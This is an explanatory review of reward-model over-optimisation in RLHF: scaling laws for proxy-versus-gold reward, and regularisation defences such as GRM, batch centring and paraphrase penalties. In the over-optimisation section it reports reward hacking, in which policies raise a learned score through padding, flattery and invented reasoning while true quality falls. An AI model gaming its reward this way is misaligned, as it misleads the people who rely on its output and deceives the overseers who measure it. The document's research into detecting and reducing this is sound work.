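# Regularised and ensemble reward models: defences against over-optimisation, and whether they hold across languages

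## Reward models and how optimising against them goes wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number meant to represent how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models to train language models on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for quality, such as giving advice or summarising a long post. In this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model, called the policy, learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

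A reward model's score is only a stand-in for human judgement. A policy trained hard enough against it can keep raising its score while its responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. The three families of defence are regularising the reward model while it trains, combining several reward models, and using conservative objectives that restrain the policy where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Whether a defence built on one kind of text, or in one language, still works in another depends on how the reward model produces its score.

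### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models learn from comparisons because people can supply comparisons in bulk. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that annotators are often better at picking the better of two responses than at writing an ideal one. However, training a policy requires a numerical reward, and a comparison only shows which response is preferred.

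The usual bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the total, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of an unbounded score, p = exp(r), turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

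Two equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points 0.88.

To train the network r, developers take a prompt x with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice the annotator really made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

When the reward model gives the chosen and rejected responses the same score, the loss is log 2, about 0.693. The loss falls to 0.127 if the chosen response scores two points higher, and rises to 2.127 if it scores two points lower. The loss never reaches zero, so training can always lower it slightly by widening the gap, even when the chosen response already scores higher.

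The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the constant could even differ between prompts without affecting the loss. The comparisons therefore determine the order of responses to one prompt and the distances between their scores, but not how high the scores for one prompt are relative to those for another. This becomes important when prompts are in several languages.

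The network is an ordinary pretrained language model, the backbone, with a small head added. The backbone turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long vector of numbers, its hidden state, and updates that vector layer by layer. In the standard design, a linear head computes a weighted sum of the entries in the last token's final-layer hidden state, which draws on the whole prompt and response. The result is a single scalar. The head starts from random weights, and developers usually train it together with the backbone. According to Lambert, most make a single pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting.

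In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts to train reward models. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single human labeller, but it was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A bias of that size does little harm when the model only grades summaries, but it matters much more when a policy is trained to maximise the model's score.

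### Two ways of optimising against the score

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Sun and van der Schaar point out that only the order of the scores matters here.

Best-of-n still amounts to a new policy, because high-scoring responses now come out more often than before. The usual measure of how far it has moved is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler): the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n a short calculation gives its size. Let u be the share of the original policy's responses that score below a given response. A single draw has u spread evenly between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below u with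 probability uⁿ, so the winner's u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over winners gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The best of 1,000 responses lies about 5.9 nats (units based on natural logarithms) from the starting policy, and the best of 60,000 lies about 10.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which papers had quoted as exact for years, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, the new policy can give the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. At n = 10 the formula already gives 1.40, against a true value of about 0.69. The formula is close when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws,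 which is a reasonable assumption for long free-form answers but not for very short ones.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (classically proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the raw score. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

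R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy and λ is the weight of the penalty. The second term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is λ times the KL divergence. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026, while many other techniques were adopted and then dropped.

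The best possible policy under the penalised reward gives each response its old probability times exp(r(x, y)/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With λ at 0.5, an extra point of reward makes a response about 7.4 times as likely relative to other responses, whether the point reflects a better response or an error in the reward model.

### Measuring the damage

Stiennon and colleagues saw this result with human judges. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties ranging from strong to weak, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation helped, but under heavier optimisation the labellers' preference for the policies' summaries fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two were anti-correlated.

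Over-optimisation differs from overfitting. According to Lambert, an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning the score even on new prompts, but the score is the wrong target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) names padding, flattery and invented reasoning as strategies that policies combine to widen the gap between the score and the quality it is meant to measure.

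Human labels are too expensive for mapping this effect in detail, because each point on a curve needs a great many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used those labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score during optimisation, which took no human labelling. Both the proxy and gold scores started from zero at the initial policy.

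The proxy score went up throughout. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, and two simple curves described it. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score was

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it held when they then tested it up to n = 60,000. The form for reinforcement learning is a little rougher because its slope at the origin is infinite, and they accept that it probably fails there.

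A worked case makes the best-of-n curve concrete. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The slope of d(α − βd) is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β) = 2. The height there is α²/(4β) = 1. (A caption in the 2022 paper gives α/2β as the maximum score; it is the place where the maximum occurs.) With the KL formula turned round to find n:

| d | KL in nats | n, roughly | Gold score |
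|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Choosing among 22,000 responses leaves the user no better off than choosing among six, and choosing among 24 million gives no gain at all. Someone tracking only the proxy score would miss this decline, because in the study that score kept rising roughly in proportion to d. By the same calculation, the gain under reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

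Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients in a way that helps in judging defences. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise. If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings only 0.75 points of gold reward on average. Under their assumptions about the noise, this slows the rise in gold reward but never reverses it, so they attribute the effect to α. They suggest that the gold reward eventually falls because optimisation carries the policy to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, and they attribute β mostly to this. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training set but stop being better beyond it, while the proxy score keeps rising with length.

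### What size and data do

In the 2022 experiments, larger proxies were safer to optimise. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy size, so the benefit of a larger proxy came entirely from its smaller β.

More data also raised the gold score and made the decline less steep, but the coefficients did not follow a simple law. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance, and repeating the same data did not get them past this threshold. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a held-out loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

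Two further results were less expected. First, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it performed better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Second, the KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result could depend on their training settings, and they tested only two policy sizes, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

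They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Within reinforcement learning, their formula suggests that developers could raise the gold score by collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model k times during optimisation. The extra gain would be βd log k if α and β stay the same each time and the distances add up. They derived this result but did not test it.

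Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these algorithms, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for length during training did not eliminate the decline in performance and may have made it worse.

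The missing law for data arrived four years after the original study. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy should move when its reward model has seen M comparisons. Their answer is that the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where K is the KL divergence allowed. Both halves come from a simple model in which the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve. A policy that moves by K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, which matches the early rise in the 2022 curves. The data set the other ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about every other response the policy knows nothing, so it can do no better than find the best of those 2M. The maximum of many bell-curve draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Under a pure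 √(log M) law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the gain by 1.4.

The experiments repeated the proxy and gold design with newer and larger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3 supplied the labels, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, the researchers found the best-of-n setting with the highest gold score, using 128 test prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, the √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, trained on clean labels, √(log M) fitted better by a statistically significant margin. The results are strong evidence that the peaks grow very slowly, but weaker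 evidence for √(log M) in particular.

Aouad and colleagues keep the square-root rise of 2022 but replace its untidy account of data with a rule that the permitted divergence should grow in step with log M. In their theory the proxy can be the average gold reward given everything the comparisons reveal, and any policy's expected proxy reward then equals its expected gold reward. Optimising harder against such a proxy never lowers the gold score, which levels off at the ceiling set by the data. Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model, but in this idealised setting only the plateau is unavoidable. The fall after it comes from using a worse proxy than the data allow, such as a network fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss. Such a network may score unfamiliar responses too high or too low, and optimisation favours those it scores too high. All three families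 of defence try to stop the policy from gaining by this.

### The gold standard is a model too

Both studies measure over-optimisation by optimising against one reward model, the proxy, and scoring the results with another, the gold model, so any errors the gold model makes about human preferences count as correct. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and add that reward models may resemble one another more than any of them resembles a human. Their gold model and proxies all used the architecture of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The 2026 study took its gold model and proxies from different families, which should reduce the resemblance, but it used only English prompts and re-weighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, as a developer would.

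A riddle in the 2022 paper shows that the gold model can also score a poor answer highly. The riddle asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten responses from the policy was a sponge, which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 100 responses, the proxy selected an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34, a clear case of over-optimisation. With n = 30,000, the selected answer was a laboured definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

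The rise and fall also appeared in the 2020 summarisation study, where the labellers were people, so it does not depend on model judges. But the coefficients, the position of the peak and the √(log M) law all come from model judges, and Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human preferences to future work.

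## Regularising the reward model

Regularisation changes how a model trains so that it fits its training data less closely, in the hope that it does better on new data. Regularising a reward model changes the scores it gives, whereas the KL penalty leaves the reward model's mistakes in place and limits how far the policy can move towards them. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty did little more than stop optimisation early. A reward model with fewer mistakes could raise the peak of the gold score as well as delay its fall.

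Most methods add a term to the loss from comparisons, with a weight λ that sets how much the term counts:

total loss = preference loss + λ · extra term.

The term "hybrid regularisation" is used loosely. Broadly, it covers any preference loss with one or more added regularising terms. A narrower definition would require a second training objective alongside the comparisons, such as predicting text. The extra term can act on the backbone's hidden states, on the overall level of the scores, or on the difference between the scores for two wordings of the same answer.

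### Keeping the backbone able to write

Early in training, corrections reach the pretrained backbone through a head whose weights are still random, so they can distort the backbone's hidden states to fit those random weights. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that this distortion hurts performance on unfamiliar data. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) looked for the same damage in reward models. They trained one model in the ordinary way on 8,000 comparisons, and another with its backbone frozen so that only the head could learn.

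On new comparisons from the same source, the ordinary model was right 66.1% of the time and the frozen one 62.2%. On HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the frozen model did better, with 68.8% against 65.1%. On MT-Bench, which records human preferences between chatbot answers, the two did equally well. With 400,000 comparisons the ordinary model did better on all three, so the damage seems to matter mainly when data are scarce.

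Their remedy, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), keeps a part that developers usually discard: the language-model head, which predicts the next token. The reward head and the language-model head read the same hidden states, and the loss combines their two tasks:

total loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text-generation loss.

In the default version, the text-generation loss falls as the language-model head assigns a higher probability to the chosen response. That head can predict words well only if the hidden states keep the information it needs, which limits how far training can change them to suit the reward head. The loss has a small default weight, α = 0.01. Setting α to 0 or 0.1 gave lower accuracy on unfamiliar data than well-chosen values in between.

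Yang and colleagues derive the extra term from a contest between the reward model and an imagined policy. The reward model r minimises

preference loss + γ · max over π of [average r − β · KL(π, π₀)].

The bracket is the average KL-penalised reward of a policy π, with β as the weight of the penalty. Training therefore favours reward models that leave even the best such policy little to gain. That policy has a known form, π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

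r(x, y) = β [log π\*(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) + log Z(x)],

and the policy's maximum gain is the average of β log Z(x).

If a set of responses has an average reward of zero, averaging the equation over that set shows that the maximum gain equals −β times the set's average of log π\* − log π₀. If the set consists of the chosen responses, lowering this gain means raising the probability π\* gives them, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Rewriting part of the preference loss in the same way produces a second candidate term, the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the direct alignment algorithms.

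In practice, GRM departs from this derivation in three ways. Training does not require the chosen responses to have an average reward of zero. The DPO and fine-tuning terms have independent weights, and each version of GRM sets one of them to zero. Most importantly, π\* in the derivation is a function of r, but GRM replaces it with the language-model head, a separate set of weights that shares only the hidden states. A reward model could therefore have a low text-generation loss and still give some bad response a very high score. The derivation motivates the added term but does not prove that it protects the reward model from being exploited by a policy.

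A side experiment supports a simpler explanation, that GRM works by preserving the backbone's features. The researchers replaced the chosen responses in the text-generation loss with web pages, scientific papers and books, which play no part in the derivation. With 400,000 comparisons, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 79.2%, close to standard GRM's 79.8%. With 40,000, it was 74.5%, below standard GRM's 78.7% but well above the 70.3% from ordinary training. They also tried a version closer to the derivation, which raises the scores of chosen responses directly but omits Z because it is computationally demanding. This version gained little, but that is weaker evidence because without Z nothing holds down the scores of the other responses.

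### GRM on unfamiliar data and under optimisation

The main experiment used Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma as the backbone and either 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large preference dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each reward model ranked correctly.

| Training method | Same source, 400K | HHH-Alignment, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K | Same source, 40K | HHH-Alignment, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K |
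|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Margin loss | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Three-member ensemble | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

GRM's gain over the ordinary reward model was far larger on HHH-Alignment than on data from the training source. With 40,000 training pairs, GRM beat the ordinary model trained on 400,000 on both unfamiliar test sets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. It also beat the ensemble, which averages the scores of three reward models and takes three times as much compute to train, except on MT-Bench with the larger dataset.

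GRM also had an advantage unrelated to its loss, a two-layer reward head where the ordinary model had a single linear layer. In *BaseReward*, a study of reward models that judge both text and images, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a two-layer head raised accuracy on one benchmark from 71.2% to 76.5%. The extra layer cannot explain all of GRM's gain, because a version of GRM with a linear head still scored 71.5% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 68.2% for ordinary training.

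With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral backbone, GRM's gain on RewardBench depended heavily on the amount of data. Its linear version raised the average from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000 pairs, but only from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000. Much of the gain with 40,000 pairs came from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%.

Results in that category should be read with care. In the same experiment, label smoothing scored 79.7% on reasoning and the margin loss 43.6%, which is worse than guessing. A flaw in the benchmark may be partly responsible. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) report in *reWordBench* that every correct maths answer in RewardBench has its result in a typeset box, while every wrong one has it under a heading. A reward model can therefore do well or badly on these items because of the layout it favours. Swapping the layouts could cut a leading model's accuracy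 from above 95% to 73%.

Accuracy on fixed comparisons is only an indirect measure of how well a reward model resists over-optimisation by a policy, so Yang and colleagues repeated the 2022 proxy and gold design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelling 20,000 pairs. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 405, GRM's gold score kept rising along with its proxy score. With the Mistral backbone, it reached about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. The ordinary model's gold score stopped improving beyond a KL divergence of about 4 nats, while its proxy score kept rising.

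Reinforcement learning widened the difference. The researchers ran PPO with no KL penalty, so only the reward model constrained the policy. The gold scores of the other methods began to fall early in training, while GRM's rose. With GPT-4o as judge and Gemma as the backbone, the policy trained with GRM beat the one trained with the ordinary reward model on 68 of 100 prompts and lost on 27. With Mistral, it won on 73 and lost on 21. Even when the researchers randomly flipped a quarter of the training comparisons, GRM's gold score peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much.

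These curves are the best evidence that regularising a reward model can reduce over-optimisation, but they cover a limited range. Best-of-405 lies about 5 nats from the starting policy, half the distance that Gao and colleagues covered, so GRM's gold score might still peak further out. The gold model also used a Mistral backbone, so a method that preserves its backbone's features could agree with it partly because both started from the same features. The Gemma results avoid this problem and also show an advantage for GRM, though a smaller one. These experiments don't test how much GRM adds when the policy also has a KL penalty, as it does in most real training.

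### Widening or capping the gap

The margin loss and label smoothing are older and simpler methods that change the preference loss itself. Writing Δ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the margin loss is

−log σ(Δ − m),

where m is larger when the original ratings of the two responses were further apart. With m = 1, a two-point lead costs 0.313 instead of 0.127, so training pushes the scores further apart. Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a small chance ε of being wrong:

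−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

With ε = 0.1, the value in these experiments, the loss is lowest when Δ is about 2.2, and any wider gap makes it worse. (The formula printed in the 2024 paper has sign errors that would turn it into a rescaled version of the ordinary loss.)

The two methods pull in opposite directions, but their effects were not consistently opposite. The margin loss raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment with 400,000 pairs and slightly lowered it with 40,000, while label smoothing lowered it both times. Under optimisation, the margin loss gave some protection in best-of-n sampling. Label smoothing did worse than the other baselines with the Mistral backbone, as the proxy score rose while the gold score fell quickly. This negative result for label smoothing is useful because it is the standard treatment for an overconfident classifier, and overconfidence is a common explanation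 for reward model failures.

### Centring the scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, also blame overconfidence, but they trace it to the hidden states. With a linear head, the score is

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where w is the head's list of weights, h is the hidden state, the bars denote the length of a vector, and ψ is the angle between the two vectors. In their experiments the length of w stayed close to its starting value of 1. Training could then widen the gap between two responses only by moving their hidden states further apart or by turning the difference between them towards w. The distance did grow during training, and it grew much more for some pairs than for others.

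From this they conclude that the growing spread in the length of hidden states is the main cause of over-optimisation. They use "over-optimisation" to describe a reward model that keeps improving on familiar comparisons but stops improving on unfamiliar ones, which is closer to what Lambert calls overfitting.

Their tests of other losses give this account mixed support. A loss that pushes each chosen response's score above zero and each rejected one's below zero should increase the spread, and it did worse than the ordinary loss. A hinge loss, which ignores any gap beyond a fixed size, sometimes did better. But a loss that divides the gap by the size of the two scores, which removes the incentive to lengthen the hidden states, did worst. The length of a hidden state evidently carries some useful information.

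Their own method, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, penalises the average score in each training batch:

total loss = preference loss + λ · (mean of all chosen and rejected scores in the batch)².

Hong and colleagues describe the squared batch mean as a penalty on extreme scores, and they give a gradient that pushes each score towards zero in proportion to its size. That gradient belongs to a different penalty, the mean of the squared scores. The gradient of the squared mean is the same for every response in the batch, however extreme its score. A batch of two responses scored +10 and −10 has a mean of zero, so it incurs no penalty.

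The term does restrain the midpoint of each pair, (r⁺ + r⁻)/2, which the preference loss leaves free. If pairs enter batches at random, the average penalty equals the squared mean of the midpoints plus their variance divided by the number of pairs in a batch. With 128 pairs and λ = 0.001, as in most of the experiments, the penalty on the variance is tiny. Yet the regularised models' hidden states varied much less in length on both familiar and unfamiliar data, an effect the published gradient does not explain.

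To measure robustness, they trained reward models on 51,200 pairs of responses written by 17 language models. A stronger reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the labels and served as the gold standard. The first test used the training prompts with new responses from the same 17 models. The second used new prompts with the same models, the third used the training prompts with responses from four different language models, and the fourth changed both. In the last three tests, each prompt had four responses, and the measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

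| Backbone | New prompts, ordinary | New prompts, centred | New prompts and writers, ordinary | New prompts and writers, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 0.616 | 0.620 | 0.507 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.684 | 0.685 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.679 | 0.702 | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.587 | 0.611 |

The gains are small. The largest, 0.024, means that the reward model agrees with ArmoRM on about 80.5% of pairs instead of 79.4%. The method also does little to reduce the drop in score caused by unfamiliar response models. Changing the response models lowered the score of the ordinary 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.070 and that of the regularised one by 0.071. For the Qwen model of that size, the drops were 0.118 and 0.110. Most of the improvement also appeared on new prompts answered by familiar models.

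The effect on reinforcement learning looks larger. Hong and colleagues trained policies with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The policy's ArmoRM score stalled in the second half of training when they used the ordinary reward model, but kept rising when they used the regularised one. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt has no effect on RLOO, so the benefit must come from better ordering of the responses or better spacing between their scores, not from centring the scores.

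A final experiment used 8-billion-parameter reward models and a stronger dataset. Reinforcement learning with the regularised model cut the average length of the policy's answers by 40%, from 2,247 to 1,337. With the ordinary reward model, the length barely changed, ending at 2,180. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers and corrects for the advantage of longer ones, the win rate was 9.02% with the regularised model and 8.41% with the ordinary one. The paper's figure of a 7% improvement is relative, and the difference is 0.61 percentage points, so the reduction in length is the more convincing result.

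Results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates content from style, suggest why the answers became shorter. Its hard items give the worse answer the more attractive style, and its easy items do the opposite. As λ rose from 0 to 0.01, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on the hard items and fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on the easy ones, while overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. The regularised model apparently gives style less weight. This may be a worthwhile trade for training a policy, because RM-Bench reports that hard accuracy predicted a policy's quality best and easy accuracy hardly predicted it. However, the ordinary model here was another team's published checkpoint, so other differences in training may have contributed.

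Measurements of the hidden states also fit this reading. In the ordinary model, their effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions they occupy, rose from 23.3 on the training data to 33.8 on RM-Bench, so unfamiliar text spread the hidden states into directions that training had hardly used. In the regularised model it barely changed, from 33.5 to 33.6.

### A case where centring did harm

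Zhang and colleagues tried centring the scores while looking for the best way to build a multimodal reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter multimodal backbone on about 200,000 preference pairs. Accuracy declined as the weight of the centring term rose from 0 to 0.1. Dividing each score by the logarithm of the response's length, to reduce the bias towards long answers, did not help either. Their final model was trained with the plain preference loss on 2.8 million pairs and set new records on multimodal benchmarks in 2025.

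This result counts against centring as a general recipe, but the penalty differs from the batch-wise one. It is

λ · (r⁺ + r⁻)²,

averaged over pairs. A high pair can no longer offset a low one, so every pair must have its midpoint near zero, even when both responses are excellent or both are terrible. A reward model sees one response at a time and cannot know what it will face. If the same good answer appears once beside a poor answer and once beside a better one, the penalty asks for two different scores.

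The loss that did badly in Hong and colleagues' tests, which pushed chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below it, imposes the same constraint. Its failure may therefore be due as much to fixing the level of every pair as to the spread of hidden states. The weight of 0.1 is also a hundred times the usual batch-wise value, and weakly constraining the average score could easily have the opposite effect to strongly constraining every pair. Zhang and colleagues judged the term by benchmark accuracy alone, so their experiment doesn't show how it would affect a policy under heavy optimisation.

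### Scoring paraphrases alike

A reward model should give an answer about the same score however it is worded. Wu and colleagues tested this by altering RewardBench items in 28 ways that should leave the better response better. The changes ranged from natural ones, such as paraphrases and typing errors, to artificial ones, such as adding quotation marks around the text or encoding the prompt in a simple letter-shift cipher. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. Two of the ten were released GRM models, so preserving the backbone's ability to generate text had not made them immune. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one with the highest accuracy on the original items no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

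Their defence penalises a reward model for scoring a response y and its paraphrase ỹ differently:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term is a regression on s, a quality rating from the dataset, whereas most reward models use comparisons. The second is the regulariser, with α = 10. The training data came from open-ended conversations, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the paraphrases. As a control, the researchers trained another model on the same paraphrases as extra examples, each with the original response's rating.

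The table shows percentage accuracy with ordinary training before the arrow and with regularisation after it. The last two columns show the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| RewardBench category | Original items | Altered items | Lost to paraphrase | Lost to other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 5.0 → 1.4 | 15.9 → 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 | 17.1 → 8.9 |
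| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 11.8 → 3.9 | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 4.9 → 5.5 | 21.9 → 16.6 |

The regularised model was also more robust to types of change that were not in its training data. In the two chat categories, regularisation cut the drop in performance from these changes by about half. Training on the extra examples without regularisation helped less, and this control model scored lower than the regularised one on altered items in every category.

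Part of the improvement, however, comes from lower accuracy on the original items. In Chat, the total loss from alteration fell by 7.4 points, 4.3 from higher accuracy on altered items and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. In Safety, accuracy fell on both, and the loss shrank only because accuracy fell further on the originals. Wu and colleagues point out that the conversations in the training data contained no explicit safety examples. But they contained no explicit code or mathematics either, and the regularised model improved on altered items in those areas.

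Surprisingly, in Chat Hard and Reasoning, the regularised model was hardly steadier, or even less steady, under paraphrase, the one change it had trained on, but much steadier under the others. The penalty may therefore work mainly by making scores less sensitive to surface details in general. That would also explain the lower accuracy on the original items if ordinary reward models get some of those right through superficial clues, such as the layout of the maths answers. The researchers favour this view, which would make accuracy on altered items the better guide to quality.

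A language-model judge also preferred the regularised model's results to the ordinary model's in up to 59% of cases, whether the models chose the best of 64 responses or supplied the winners for fine-tuning a policy. It still preferred them in 52% to 58% of cases when the researchers compared only answers of nearly equal length. The judge was the same Llama model that had written the paraphrases, so agreement from an independent judge would make the result more convincing. Choosing among 64 responses moves the policy only about 3.2 nats, which is too little to show whether the penalty delays or prevents a fall in quality under heavy optimisation.

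### New domains, but only English

All these experiments varied the subject, writer or format. GRM was tested on safety, chat and reasoning comparisons from outside its training pool, and the batch-wise method on new prompts, new response models and RM-Bench's questions on chat, mathematics, code and safety. The paraphrase penalty was trained on open-ended conversation and tested on safety, code and mathematics, while the centring experiment in *BaseReward* covered text with images. None of the experiments tested a reward model in a language other than English. reWordBench came closest, because one of its 28 changes translated text into Spanish and back five times, but the text given to the reward models was still in English.

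The reasons to expect protection against over-optimisation in other languages differ by mechanism. GRM's text-generation loss preserves the features the backbone needs to predict the text in GRM's training data. If that text is English, the loss helps preserve features for other languages only to the extent that they overlap with the English ones.

Batch-wise centring still allows a language offset, which is a difference in the average score given to the same content in two languages. If the English half of a batch averages +1 and the Korean half averages −1, the batch mean is zero and so is the penalty. The paraphrase penalty could penalise such an offset directly, because a translation is a paraphrase in another language. Developers would have to include translated pairs in training, whereas Wu and colleagues used only paraphrases within one language.

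## Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can agree on almost all of them and still give very different scores to an unfamiliar response. If one model in an ensemble overrates such a response and the others do not, combining their scores reduces the error, and their disagreement suggests that the score may be unreliable. Regularisation is meant to prevent such errors in a single reward model, whereas an ensemble can reduce their effect as long as its members make different errors.

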